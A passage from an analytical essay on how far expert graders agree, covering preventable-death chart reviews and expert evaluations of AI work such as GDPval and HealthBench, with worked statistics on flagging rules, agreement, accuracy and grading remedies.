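With the numbers above, the corrected rate is (0.0665 − 0.05) / 0.55, or 3%, which matches the true rate. But when failures are rare, a small error in the specificity estimate can make the corrected rate badly wrong. If the analyst estimated specificity at 97% when it was really 95%, the corrected rate would be 6.4%. An estimate of 93% would give a rate slightly below zero, which is impossible.

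The simplest models also assume that reviewers make their errors independently within each group. Reviewers who all know that the patient died may share a hindsight bias, and the model would then treat their shared false alarms as real failures. *The democratic fallacy in matters of clinical opinion* (Byass, 2011) warns against mistaking a majority opinion for the truth. Latent class analysis is more careful than a majority vote, but it still relies only on the reviewers' opinions.

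### The Ottawa study

*The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* applied latent class analysis to the 480 deaths at an Ottawa hospital over three months. A physician and a nurse each summarized every chart, and another physician combined the summaries into one account, leaving out any judgment of whether care was appropriate. Four physicians, drawn at random from a group of 13, then rated each death from 0 (not preventable) to 100.

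The model divided the deaths into two groups, which the researchers labeled "nonpreventable" and "possibly preventable." The second group made up 8.4% of the deaths (95% interval 5.2% to 11.6%). If a rating above 50 counts as a flag, a single reviewer had a sensitivity of 25.0% and a specificity of 99.4% for detecting it. The formula then gives an apparent rate of

0.084 × 0.25 + 0.916 × 0.006 = 0.0265,

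which matches the ratings, since 51 of 1,920 (2.7%) were above 50. A single reviewer would therefore find fewer than a third as many deaths as the model put in the possibly preventable group. The balance point for these error rates is only 0.8%, far below the 20% in Hayward and colleagues' rule of thumb.

But the researchers concluded that better care would have prevented only some of the possibly preventable deaths, and they could not tell how many. Even in this group, half of the ratings were in the lowest quarter of the scale. If better care would have prevented a quarter of the group's deaths, the true rate would be 2.1%, and the reviewers' 2.7% would be a slight overcount. The same ratings can therefore undercount failures under one definition and overcount them under another.

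The model assigned 31 deaths to the group. There were only four for which at least half of the reviewers thought both that different hospital care might have prevented the death and that the patient would probably have been alive three months later. Hayward and Hofer's estimate also became very small once they took life expectancy into account.

The error rates are uncertain too. The 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 0% to 32%, and the one for specificity from 55% to 99.7%. A specificity of 55% is incompatible with the ratings, because it would put more than 40% of them above 50. That limit probably arose because the model identified quite different groups in some of the resampled datasets that the researchers used to calculate the interval.

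The study's reliability figures for one reviewer (0.14) and for the mean of four (0.68) don't fit together, possibly because the second was calculated for 13 reviewers. Thirteen took part, but only four rated each death, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.68 for the mean of 13 when the figure for one is 0.14. If so, the mean of four ratings had a reliability of only about 0.39 and was a weaker basis for classifying a death than the published figure suggests.

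### How the flagging rule moves the count

When several reviewers read each case, the researcher has to decide how many must flag it before it counts as a failure, and different rules can produce very different totals from the same verdicts. California Healthline's *New Study Questions Results of 1999 Institute of Medicine Report* describes a reanalysis of 500 records from Utah and Colorado, in which the number of reported errors fell when researchers used three reviewers instead of one and required them to be highly confident. Depending on the rule, the national total could range from 50% below the Institute of Medicine's figure to 30% above it.

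The table compares several rules under two invented models, both with a true failure rate of 3%. In the first, every reviewer has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95% on every case. In the second, case severity follows a bell curve and the worst 3% of cases are failures. Each reviewer's score is the severity plus random error, and the mean of three scores has a reliability of 0.45. A reviewer flags every case they score above the true cutoff.

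| Rule | First model: share flagged | First model: flags that are correct | Second model: share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 6.7% | 27% | 19% |
| Any of three flags | 16.6% | 17% | 43% |
| At least two of three flag | 2.6% | 73% | 12% |
| All three flag | 0.7% | 98% | 2% |
| Mean of three scores is above the cutoff | – | – | 10% |

Counting a case when any reviewer flags it gives by far the highest total, because each additional reviewer adds another chance of a false alarm. This rule works for finding dangerous cases if someone checks every flag afterward, but not for estimating how common they are. Requiring all three reviewers to agree nearly eliminates false alarms in the first model but misses 78% of the real failures.

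A majority vote gives almost the right total in the first model and four times the right total in the second. In the first model, two of the three reviewers rarely raise a false alarm on the same case. In the second, a case just short of the cutoff can easily draw two false alarms, and there are many such cases. Real records probably resemble the second model, since a death that falls just short of preventable is harder to judge than one that was clearly inevitable. But real ratings are far more skewed than a bell curve, so the table is not a reliable guide to the size of the error in real reviews.

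Hayward and colleagues combined data from earlier studies with simulations and found that using the majority view of three reviewers could overestimate preventable deaths by 50% to 100% compared with a reliable measurement, such as one based on 50 reviewers per case. In the second model, the mean of 50 scores would be above the cutoff in about 3.5% of cases, close to the true 3%.

A majority verdict on an individual case is also less reliable than one might expect. Forster and colleagues found in 2007 that, at a 3% adverse event rate, a case flagged by two of three physicians had only a 51% chance of being a real adverse event. This figure seems to apply when exactly two physicians flag the case. Their error rates imply that about 74% of cases flagged by at least two would be real adverse events.

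A researcher can add up the estimated probabilities instead of applying a cutoff to an average score. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, recommend this for estimating how many deaths were preventable. They imagine 100 deaths that each had a 20% chance of being preventable. Adding the probabilities gives the expected total of 20, but a rule that counts only chances above 50% finds none. If each chance is 60%, adding them gives the expected total of 60, but the same rule counts all 100.

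In Ottawa, the average rating was 5.7 out of 100. Treating the ratings as probabilities gives about 27 preventable deaths among the 480, whereas counting only ratings above 50 gives about 13 per reviewer. The higher figure is correct only if the ratings are accurate on average. The correct rating for a death that was certainly not preventable is zero, so a reviewer can only err upward. With hundreds of such deaths, small errors could add several deaths to the estimate.

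Abel and Lyratzopoulos were responding to a British government plan to rank hospitals by avoidable deaths, using reviews of 2,000 deaths a year. If about 5% of those deaths were preventable, reviewers would find roughly 100 across some 160 hospitals. Most hospitals would have one or none, so their ranks would depend largely on chance even if the reviewers made no mistakes.

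## Expert grading of AI work against these baselines

Examiners and chart reviewers usually judge one piece of work at a time. In some of the largest evaluations of AI work, experts instead compare two pieces, often one by an AI system and one by a professional. Several of these evaluations report how often the experts disagree, so they can be compared with peer review, essay scoring and chart review.

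### How GDPval measures agreement

OpenAI built GDPval to compare AI models with professionals on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and financial analysis (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks from their own work and supplied a finished deliverable for each, such as a spreadsheet or a slide presentation. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. To grade the work, another professional from the same occupation reads the request and any reference files, then ranks unlabeled deliverables from people and AI models.

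The researchers ran each model three times on each of the 220 public tasks in the set and had three experts grade each result. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts may sometimes have guessed which deliverable came from a model, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

An expert's verdict counts as 1 for the AI deliverable, 0 for the human one and 0.5 for a tie. For two experts with verdicts H₁ and H₂,

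agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|.

Two experts with opposite preferences count as having no agreement, and if one calls a tie while the other has a preference, they count as half agreeing. Agreement averaged 70.8% across pairs of experts, which the paper rounds to 71%.

Patwardhan and colleagues repeat the 71% figure for agreement between experts in the 2026 conference version of *GDPval*, and no newer figure seems to be available. The models have improved since the 2025 paper, in which the best one won or tied 47.6% of comparisons with professionals. A later poster for *GDPval* reports about 74% for the top model. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks benchmark results, shows only wins by default, so its figures are lower.

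Weighted kappa can handle ordered verdicts like GDPval's, although Patwardhan and colleagues argue that the ordering makes kappa less suitable. GDPval's measure is the observed agreement in a kappa that weights differences by their size. Assuming no ties, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa 0.42 if the AI deliverable won half the comparisons, or 56% and 0.34 if it won a third. The lower kappa is probably closer to the true value, because win rates for OpenAI's models ran from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5.

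### Research reports

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had experts compare 5,651 pairs of long reports that AI systems had written from web searches. Three experts from a pool of 16 judged each pair and could not declare a tie. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, for a Fleiss' kappa of 0.428. All three agreed on 57.8% of pairs, compared with 25% if they had chosen at random.

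Agreement was higher for reports on law and regulation (kappa 0.503) than for reports on the arts (0.348). If verdicts were evenly balanced, these kappas would correspond to agreement on about 75% and 67% of pairs. The experts only needed a master's degree and the ability to read long reports critically, so the law figure doesn't measure agreement between lawyers. GDPval does use lawyers and financial professionals, but doesn't report agreement by occupation.

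Some of the study's design choices lowered agreement and others raised it. Lv and colleagues removed reports with evident factual errors and kept only the two best for each question, which made the choice harder. They also trained the experts on practice pairs and told them which qualities should take priority when one report was better in some ways and worse in others. Batches with a kappa below 0.4 went back for review. If the review changed verdicts before the final calculation, 0.428 is somewhat too high.

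### Medical answers and consultations

HealthBench is a large dataset for evaluating AI answers to health questions. Physicians decide whether an answer meets a written criterion, such as seeking missing information. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases and marked the criterion as met 77% of the time. At that rate, they would agree about 65% of the time by chance, so their 77.5% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.36.

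Borgohain and Mariathas also cite HealthBench's range of 55% to 75% for agreement between physicians. These figures seem to be macro-F1 scores, which give equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. Random verdicts at HealthBench's pass rate would score about 50% on this measure, and 77.5% raw agreement corresponds to about 68%, which falls within HealthBench's range.

They attribute 2.4% of the variance in verdicts to the physicians' general severity, 15.8% to differences between criteria and the remaining 81.8% to pattern and occasion noise. The last figure overstates the noise because their model has no separate term for the answer being graded, so it also includes real differences between answers that physicians agree about. A kappa of 0.36 implies that these differences make up about a fifth of the variance, which leaves about 60% for noise. Missing context or ambiguous wording in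 the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect.

In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026), an AI system and 17 audiologists (hearing specialists) each interviewed a simulated patient. Two of four blinded raters scored each consultation. A single rater's overall score had a reliability of 0.57, and the mean of two raters' scores had a reliability of 0.73. All four raters scored the AI higher on average than the audiologists, but the gap ranged from 0.64 to 2.34 points on a five-point scale.

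The AI consultations averaged 4.30 and the audiologists' averaged 2.96, and this large gap probably raised these reliability figures. If the researchers pooled both kinds of consultation to calculate reliability, the gap supplied about 60% of the variance in the averaged scores. By a rough calculation that assumes equal error in both groups, the reliability of one rater within either group would be only about 0.2. The raters may therefore not have been good at ranking the AI's consultations against each other.

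Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, asked five senior specialists to score reports on 60 patients by 16 AI models and 60 doctors. They report a reliability of 0.75 to 0.94, depending on what the specialists were judging, but these figures describe the mean of all five. The Spearman–Brown formula, worked backward, gives the reliability of one specialist:

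| Part of the report | Mean of five | One specialist | One, AI reports only | One, doctors' reports only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western diagnosis | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Treatment principle | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Prescription | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| How to take the medicine | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The higher reliability figures for AI reports may reflect wider differences in quality among the 16 models than among the doctors, so they don't show that the specialists judged AI work more carefully. Some of the models were very weak. One gave the same diagnosis in 42 of its 60 reports, and experts can easily agree that such a model is worse than GPT-5. The doctors were probably closer to each other in quality, and reliability falls when the work being graded varies less, an effect called range restriction.

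### Putting the results on one scale

For yes-or-no verdicts, kappa can serve as a common scale. Studies that report scores need a conversion. If scores follow a bell curve and each grader sorts the work into a better and a worse half, a single-grader reliability of r gives

κ = (2 / π) × arcsin(r).

A reliability of 0.57 becomes a kappa of 0.39, because a verdict of "better" or "worse" discards some of the information in a score.

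| What the experts judged | Reported result | Kappa for one expert |
|---|---|---|
| Journal manuscripts | kappa 0.17 | 0.17 |
| NeurIPS papers | reliability 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Norwegian grant applications | reliability 0.18–0.29 | 0.12–0.19 |
| Whether a death was preventable | median reliability 0.33 | 0.21 |
| AI answers after back surgery (Kara and Işık) | reliability 0.25 | 0.16 |
| AI audiology consultations | reliability 0.57 | 0.39 |
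| AI reports in Chinese medicine | reliability 0.37–0.76 | 0.24–0.55 |
| HealthBench answers | 77.5% agreement | 0.36 |
| GDPval deliverables | 70.8% agreement | 0.34–0.42 |
| AI research reports | kappa 0.43 | 0.43 |

An expert on GDPval seems to be about as consistent as a NeurIPS committee, for which the two experiments produced kappas of 0.33 in 2014 and 0.35 in 2021. A single NeurIPS reviewer, at 0.19, is a fairer comparison because each committee combined the scores of three or four reviewers, discussed them and chose about a quarter of a large pool. Most of the AI studies show considerably more agreement than 0.19.

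This doesn't show that AI work is easier to judge in general. When graders compare two deliverables, it doesn't matter that some graders are harsher than others, and a grader who compares reports on the same question doesn't have to weigh one research topic against another. Several of the studies also trained their graders or included work of very different quality. In the study by Kara and Işık, where most answers received the top mark, agreement was no better than in peer review.

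### What 71% agreement implies about accuracy

If there is a correct verdict on every pair of deliverables, agreement can be used to estimate how often an expert is right. Suppose ties don't occur, each expert is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)².

For 71% agreement, q is about 0.82. A majority of three experts is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

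q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 0.92.

The improvement depends on whether the experts agree. When all three agree, they are right 99% of the time, but a two-to-one majority is right only 82% of the time, no more often than a single expert. A research team that can afford more graders should therefore have them grade the pairs on which the first three disagreed.

A shared bias can make these estimates much too optimistic. Suppose that on a fifth of pairs the worse report is better written, and experts choose it 82% of the time because of the writing. On the other pairs, they choose the better report 82% of the time. Agreement is still 71%, because two experts agree equally often whether each is right 82% of the time or wrong 82% of the time. But one expert is now right on only 69% of pairs, and a majority of three on 75%. Even a hundred experts could not get beyond 80%, because most of them would choose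 the worse report whenever it was better written.

The model also fails if pairs differ greatly in difficulty, for example if 42% of pairs have an obvious winner and experts effectively choose at random in the rest.

| Assumption | Two experts agree | One expert right | Majority of three right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, equal difficulty | 71% | 82% | 92% |
| Shared bias on a fifth of pairs | 71% | 69% | 75% |
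| Obvious winner in 42%, coin flips in the rest | 71% | 71% | 71% |

Three experts per pair can't distinguish these cases. With three yes-or-no verdicts, the rate of agreement determines the share of unanimous pairs, so that share is about 57% in every row. A fourth expert would help separate the first case from the third. Four experts would split evenly on 13% of pairs if all pairs were equally difficult, and on 22% if the experts were flipping coins on the hard ones. Adding more experts would not reveal the shared bias, however many were added.

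Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% agreement between experts as a practical upper bound for a computer that predicts the majority verdict. That is correct only if experts disagree on cases where each verdict is effectively a coin flip. If the disagreements are instead independent errors, a perfect judge would match the majority about 92% of the time.

The same uncertainty affects comparisons with NeurIPS. If experts' errors were independent, two separate panels of three would agree on about 85% of GDPval comparisons, a kappa of 0.70. If experts disagree only on comparisons where each of them is in effect picking at random, the panels would agree no more often than two individuals do. Telling these cases apart would require a second panel to grade the same work, as at NeurIPS.

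### Four predictions for AI work

The research on older fields suggests four predictions about expert grading of AI work:

1. Agreement falls as AI work approaches the human standard.
2. Specialist credentials alone do not raise agreement.
3. Counts of severe failures depend on the rule for flagging them.
4. High agreement does not show that the graders are right.

Data on AI work bear directly on the first and third. The evidence on the second is weak, and none of the studies described here was designed to test the fourth.

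### Agreement as models improve

Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed most about the less capable models, which fits the first prediction. They explain that weak deliverables are easier to tell from human ones and less likely to win. Much of the effect follows from the win rates alone. If two experts each gave GPT-4o a win at random 12.5% of the time, they would agree on 78% of its deliverables. At GPT-5's win rate of 39.0%, they would agree on only 52%. The paper doesn't report kappa for each model, so it's unclear whether experts were also worse at telling a stronger model's good deliverables from its bad ones.

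In *ClinConsensus* (2026), an evaluation of Chinese medical models, two groups of physicians checked answers from 23 model runs against lists of criteria. Macro-F1 between the groups fell below 0.6 in about 5% to 7% of cases for the three models with the highest agreement, compared with about 28% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. If these two models met most of the criteria, the physicians would have had few failures to agree on, and one disputed failure could have lowered macro-F1 for a case considerably.

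In HealthBench, physicians disagreed more about borderline answers than about clearly good ones. Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge that much of this pattern arises because they measured an answer's quality by the share of physicians who passed it. Physicians can't have disagreed much about an answer that nearly all of them passed. When Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality without using the case in question, the relationship between quality and disagreement was much weaker but did not disappear.

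Agreement about which deliverable is better should rise again once AI work is clearly better than human work. In 107 of 115 comparisons in the audiology study, a rater who scored both consultations for the same case preferred the AI's. Two raters who each preferred the AI's that often would agree at least 87% of the time, even if their exceptions were unrelated. The best GDPval model now wins or ties about 74% of the time, so experts may already agree more about its work than they did about the work of models close to parity in 2025.

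### Whether credentials help

In grant review, specialists did not agree with each other more than other reviewers did. Borgohain and Mariathas looked for an effect of specialty in HealthBench and found that physicians who graded answers in their own specialty disagreed about as often as other physicians. However, they had to guess each physician's specialty from the kinds of questions that person had graded. On average, only 42% of a physician's questions came from that physician's most common specialty, so many of the guesses were probably wrong, and the study could have missed a real effect.

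Comparing GDPval with Lv and colleagues' study of research reports also gives little reason to expect specialists to agree more than general readers. GDPval's graders came from the relevant occupation and spent over an hour on each comparison. Lv and colleagues used educated readers from a general pool and suggested 10 to 15 minutes per pair. Agreement was 71% in both studies. However, the tasks were too different for a fair test, and GDPval's experts might agree more than general readers would on the same deliverables.

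A fair test would have specialists and nonspecialists grade the same AI work with the same instructions, and would count the errors each group finds.

### How the flagging rule changes the result

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), experts judged comments from human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals. Two experts checked each of 908 comments for correctness and agreed on 85.8% of them. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.28 because the experts considered most comments correct. Using Gwet's estimate of chance agreement instead raised the coefficient to 0.82.

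The published agreement rates and kappas make it possible to work out roughly how many comments the experts called incorrect, assuming that both experts in a pair did so equally often:

| Who called the comment incorrect | Human comments | AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| At least one expert | 17% | 20% |
| Both experts | 2% | 7% |

AI reviewers made only slightly more errors than human reviewers under the first rule, but nearly four times as many under the second. The experts agreed more often about errors in AI comments than about errors in human comments, possibly because the AI errors were more obvious.

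In the audiology study, Li and colleagues used the stricter kind of rule, counting a failure only when both raters marked "No" on a safety question. One AI consultation and 17 of the 58 human ones failed the question about whether the consultation appropriately referred the patient for urgent or specialist care. If the raters' kappa on this question was 0.4, counting a failure when either rater marked "No" would give about 4 AI failures and 34 human ones. The AI would still do much better, but the human failure rate would rise from 29% to about 59%.

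The figures for GDPval also depend on individual judgments. Patwardhan and colleagues took cases in which GPT-5 had lost to the human deliverable and asked other experts how bad its work was. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic," meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and about another 26% were "bad." In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's, which is close to the 24% expected from a 39% win rate and 71% agreement.

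If experts disagree that often about which deliverable is better, some of the "catastrophic" ratings are probably false alarms. The formula for apparent rates gives the reported 3% from a true rate of 1% if experts recognized 60% of catastrophic failures and wrongly applied the label to 2.4% of the others. The true rate could also be higher than 3% if experts missed dangerous errors. Rating every flagged case and a sample of the rest a second time would help show which is more likely.

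### Agreement without correctness

Testing the fourth prediction directly would require giving experts AI work with known errors and checking whether experts who agree closely also find the errors. Existing studies offer indirect evidence. The specialists in Xie and colleagues' study gave leading AI models higher scores than they gave doctors, and the specialists' average scores were highly reliable. Yet the researchers also found that the models invented medical history, prescribed more ingredients and higher total doses than doctors, and sometimes recommended pangolin scales, which come from an endangered animal.

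These findings don't prove that the scores were wrong. A prescription can differ from a doctor's and still be reasonable, and the study doesn't report how the specialists scored the reports that contained invented content. They may have noticed the problems and lowered those scores, but still preferred the models' advice overall. Checking those scores would be a simple next step.

In the audiology study, Li and colleagues used the same 21 criteria to improve the AI system and to grade it against audiologists, which could have given the raters a shared bias toward the AI. The raters didn't know which consultations came from the AI, but blinding could not remove a bias that came from the criteria. The researchers also found that some of the AI's written rules would need revision before clinical use. Under one rule, the AI was not to seek urgent care again for a new or sudden symptom that a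 specialist had already evaluated, with no exception for patients who were getting worse. The AI still did far better than the audiologists on the question about appropriate referral, perhaps because few of the simulated patients got worse after seeing a specialist.

Very specific criteria can raise agreement almost to 100%. In *MKA* (2026), a study of AI systems on professional tasks, human raters gave the same pass or fail verdict on 99.8% of criteria (kappa 0.996). HealthBench's physicians also applied written criteria but reached a kappa of only about 0.36, partly because many of those criteria require judging what a good answer should do. Very specific criteria, like narrow essay rubrics, can also leave out important parts of quality.

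## Which remedies have carried over to AI grading

Evaluations of AI work already use most of the remedies that journals, funders, examination boards and hospitals have tried. But few of the studies below were designed to test whether those remedies improved the grades.

### More independent graders

In the older fields, averaging independent scores raised reliability about as much as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. Most of the AI evaluations described here use two or three graders per item. HealthBench has 60,896 physician grades for 29,511 model responses, about two per response, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, also used two physicians, who agreed on 75.6% of 911 verdicts (kappa 0.51).

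The table shows the formula's predictions for several studies. They treat kappa as the reliability of one yes-or-no verdict, which is a reasonable approximation when graders give each verdict at similar rates.

| Evaluation | Graders per item | Reliability of one | Reliability of the mean | Graders needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kara and Işık (accuracy) | 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 9 |
| HealthBench | 2 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 6 |
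| GDPval | 3 | 0.34–0.42 | 0.61–0.69 | 5–6 |
| Lv and colleagues | 3 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 4 |
| *JHealthBench-L* | 2 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 3 |
| AI audiology consultations | 2 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 3 |

Extra graders are expensive when the work is long. Experts grading a GDPval task for the first time took 109 minutes on average, which Patwardhan and colleagues value at $86. With three results per task and three experts per result, the 220 public tasks require 1,980 gradings per model.

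However, a benchmark's main result is usually an average over many items, and random errors on different items partly cancel. If a team can afford 300 gradings and a single grader has a reliability of 0.36, grading 300 items once each would give a margin of error about a quarter smaller than grading 100 items three times each. The team would still need some overlap between graders to measure agreement, and enough graders that one harsh person could not shift the average. Writing new items may also cost more than grading old ones again. GDPval's tasks, for example, each went through an average of five human reviews before use.

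Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, illustrate the difference between a reliable average and reliable verdicts on single items. They trained a language model to write research plans, then had 25 machine learning experts compare its plans with the untrained version's. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 research goals, and 70% of their verdicts favored the trained model. They were unanimous on only 33 goals, 31 of them in favor of the trained model. That is slightly less agreement than would be expected if each expert had chosen at random with a 70% chance of picking the trained model, which would have produced about 37 unanimous goals, 34 of them in its favor.

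The experts' verdicts therefore support the overall conclusion but show little sign of agreement about which plans had improved. Tied scores may have reduced the number of goals on which the experts were unanimous. The experts' majority verdicts matched GPT-5's more often than chance would predict, so they probably contained some information about individual plans.

### Written criteria

Rubrics helped essay markers agree, but they can leave out qualities that are hard to describe. HealthBench's rubrics combine criteria written for one conversation with 34 "consensus" criteria that apply to many. *Does the Citation Matter?* used rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. The typical overview had 12 criteria. About 70% of all criteria described content an answer should include, and the rest described content it should avoid.

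The language model GPT-4.1 applied these criteria one at a time. Its verdicts can be checked against physician grades only for the consensus criteria, but 85% of the criteria in the study of AI Overviews were specific to a conversation. GPT-4.1 may apply those equally well, but the check doesn't show whether it does.

GDPval's main grading method is closer to implicit review. Experts rank whole deliverables and explain their choices in writing. Patwardhan and colleagues then sorted the explanations into common reasons for losing. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they did not follow instructions. This method lets experts consider anything they find important, but two experts who notice the same faults may weigh them differently.

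Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026) compared narrow and broad criteria in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*. Ten resident physicians played patients in video consultations with either a primary care doctor or one of three AI systems, including Google's experimental AI co-clinician. After each consultation, the resident gave 14 global ratings from 1 to 5, such as how clearly the doctor or AI explained things, and completed a checklist written for that case. Each checklist item was scored from 0 to 2, with a description of what each score required. An item had to be visible in the recording and important enough that omitting it could change the patient's care.

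A second resident repeated ten of the 20 scenarios. Shah and colleagues used Kendall's tau-b to compare how the two residents' scores ranked the doctors, the AI co-clinician and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime. Tau-b is 1 when two rankings match, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. It ranged from 0.55 to 0.92 for the case-specific scores and from −0.06 to 0.86 for the global ratings.

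| Topic | Case-specific score | Global ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a history | 0.88 | 0.86 (family history), 0.73 (past medical history) |
| Diagnosis | 0.55 (clinical reasoning) | 0.71 (differential diagnosis) |
| Treatment | 0.59 (treatment steps) | 0.64 (management plan) |
| Communication | 0.61 | 0.14 (explaining clearly), −0.06 (addressing concerns) |

The case-specific scores were clearly more reproducible than the global ratings for communication, but not for diagnosis or treatment. A global question about something concrete, such as family history, was also highly reproducible. Part of the case-specific scores' advantage may have come from adding up several items, whose errors partly cancel, whereas each global rating was a single score.

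These figures are also uncertain because they depend on only ten scenarios. The two residents each took part in and scored a separate conversation, so the differences between their scores include real differences in how the doctor or AI system behaved.

The case-specific criteria revealed problems that were easy to miss in the global ratings. On the global ratings, the AI co-clinician came fairly close to the doctors on differential diagnosis (73% to the doctors' 84%) and management plans (82% to 90%). On the checklists, it scored only 67% for identifying warning signs, while the doctors scored 87%. In one case it did not adequately ask a depressed patient about self-harm. But Shah and colleagues also cite a 1998 study of medical education in which global ratings were more reliable across cases and more valid than checklists. That result may not carry over to AI systems, because students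 who take a good history may be likely to ask about self-harm too, while an AI system can sound professional and still leave out the question.

### Training, qualifying tests and seeded items

Examination boards train markers, test them and monitor them with pre-scored answers, although none of the studies described earlier measured the effect of each step separately. GDPval required its recruited experts to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. It is unclear from the paper whether the additional experts OpenAI recruited for grading took the same quiz. Before the consultation study began, raters received a scoring manual, scored the same practice encounters and discussed their differences. Neither study compares trained graders with untrained ones, so the effect of the training is unknown.

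By hiding a few seeds (reports with known serious errors) among the reports being graded, researchers can learn more about a group of graders than about one person. Suppose five of every 100 reports an expert grades are seeds. An expert who catches 60% of such errors would still catch all five about 8% of the time and look perfect. If 20 experts with that ability each grade five seeds, the pooled estimate of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

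The seeds also need to resemble real failures. For *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND study, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) had one language model write answers to deserve a particular score. They kept an answer only if a second model gave it that score and it was not too similar to the others. An expert then checked the labels. Machine graders tuned on these artificial answers often did worse on real ones. The researchers suspect that the artificial answers did not represent the real ones well. Human experts who pass a test made of artificial errors might also miss real errors. Examination boards have a similar problem when they choose seeds that are too easy.

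### Discussion and adjudication

Discussion made members of the same grant panel, and pairs of chart reviewers, agree with each other but hardly increased their agreement with reviewers outside their group. In AI evaluations, researchers often use adjudication to turn conflicting verdicts into one reference label. This is useful when they need an answer key for testing a machine grader, but it can make the graders' judgments seem more certain than they were.

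In *JHealthBench-L*, macro-F1 between the two physicians was 0.756. Their agreement with the adjudicated labels was higher, at 0.858 for the first physician and 0.898 for the second. These are the scores to expect if adjudication kept every verdict the physicians shared and sided with one of them whenever they disagreed. If so, the second physician prevailed in about 58% of the disagreements.

Whether a machine grader appears to be as good as a physician depends on the comparison researchers choose. The Japanese study uses 0.756, the agreement between the physicians, as its reference line for machine graders. A machine that scored 0.80 against the adjudicated labels would be above that line but below both physicians' scores against the same labels. The second comparison unfairly favors the physicians, because their verdicts helped to create the labels.

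*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) avoids this problem. Three senior physicians judged 159 answers without seeing one another's verdicts, and none had helped write the rubrics. The researchers then compared each physician with a reference based on the other two. When those two disagreed, a fourth physician decided.

Its standard for accepting the machine grader is less strict. The machine could pass if its score reached the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if the 95% interval around its score included the physicians' average. The second rule is easier to meet with a small sample, because the interval is wider.

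Keeping the original verdicts lets other researchers check results or ask new questions. HealthBench's file of physician grades is public, and Borgohain and Mariathas used it to study the causes of disagreement. *JHealthBench-L* and *Does the Citation Matter?* used it to test machine graders. Dev and colleagues preserved disagreement by adding up three people's votes on whether an AI system had complied with each harmful request, instead of taking the majority. A score of 1 out of 3 could mean partial compliance or one mistaken grader, but it at least shows that the graders disagreed.

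### Correcting for severity

Adjusting for harsh and lenient reviewers made little difference at NeurIPS or the Norwegian funders. GDPval avoids most of the problem of differing severity by using pairwise comparison. Shah and colleagues included the resident and the scenario in their statistical model, but they used the model only for significance tests and reported unadjusted average scores. Each resident scored all four kinds of consultation for the same scenario, so a harsh resident lowered all four scores. This design had already removed most of the effect of severity from the comparison.

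Adjusting for who the grader is does not always correct for how harshly they grade. Dev and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with three nonexperts on 48 biology answers, measuring how far their scores were from experts' scores on average, as a share of the scale. GPT-4.1's error was 5.3 percentage points smaller than the nonexperts'. When they added a separate term for each grader, the difference fell to 1.5 points and was no longer statistically significant.

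But distance from the experts' scores ignores direction, so a harsh grader and a lenient one can be the same distance away. The model also cannot separate the effect of the individual grader from the effect of being a machine, because a grader's identity determines whether it is a machine. The adjusted result probably compares GPT-4.1 with only one of the three nonexperts, because its baseline error is 13.7%, whereas the average for all three was 18.7%.

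Severity accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in HealthBench verdicts, so correcting for it there would achieve little. Correcting for severity matters more when humans and machines apply different standards, as they did when grading the research plans discussed below.

### Grading a random sample twice

The NeurIPS experiments measured noise by sending a random tenth of papers to two committees. Some AI evaluations do this on a smaller scale to measure how well people agree before comparing them with a machine. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, had two physicians grade 50 randomly selected cases. The clinical reasoning benchmark also used a random sample of 159 answers, three from each of 53 diseases or conditions.

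Small samples give only a rough estimate of agreement. If two physicians agreed on 75% of 50 unrelated verdicts, the 95% interval would run from about 63% to 87%. With 911 verdicts, it would run from about 72% to 78%. Verdicts about the same answer are related, so the true intervals would be wider.

Duplicate grading shows how noisy the grades are and how many graders would help, but it doesn't by itself make any grade more reliable. In the consultation study, a second resident repeated the whole consultation, which is more than most studies duplicate.

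### Machine graders as second readers

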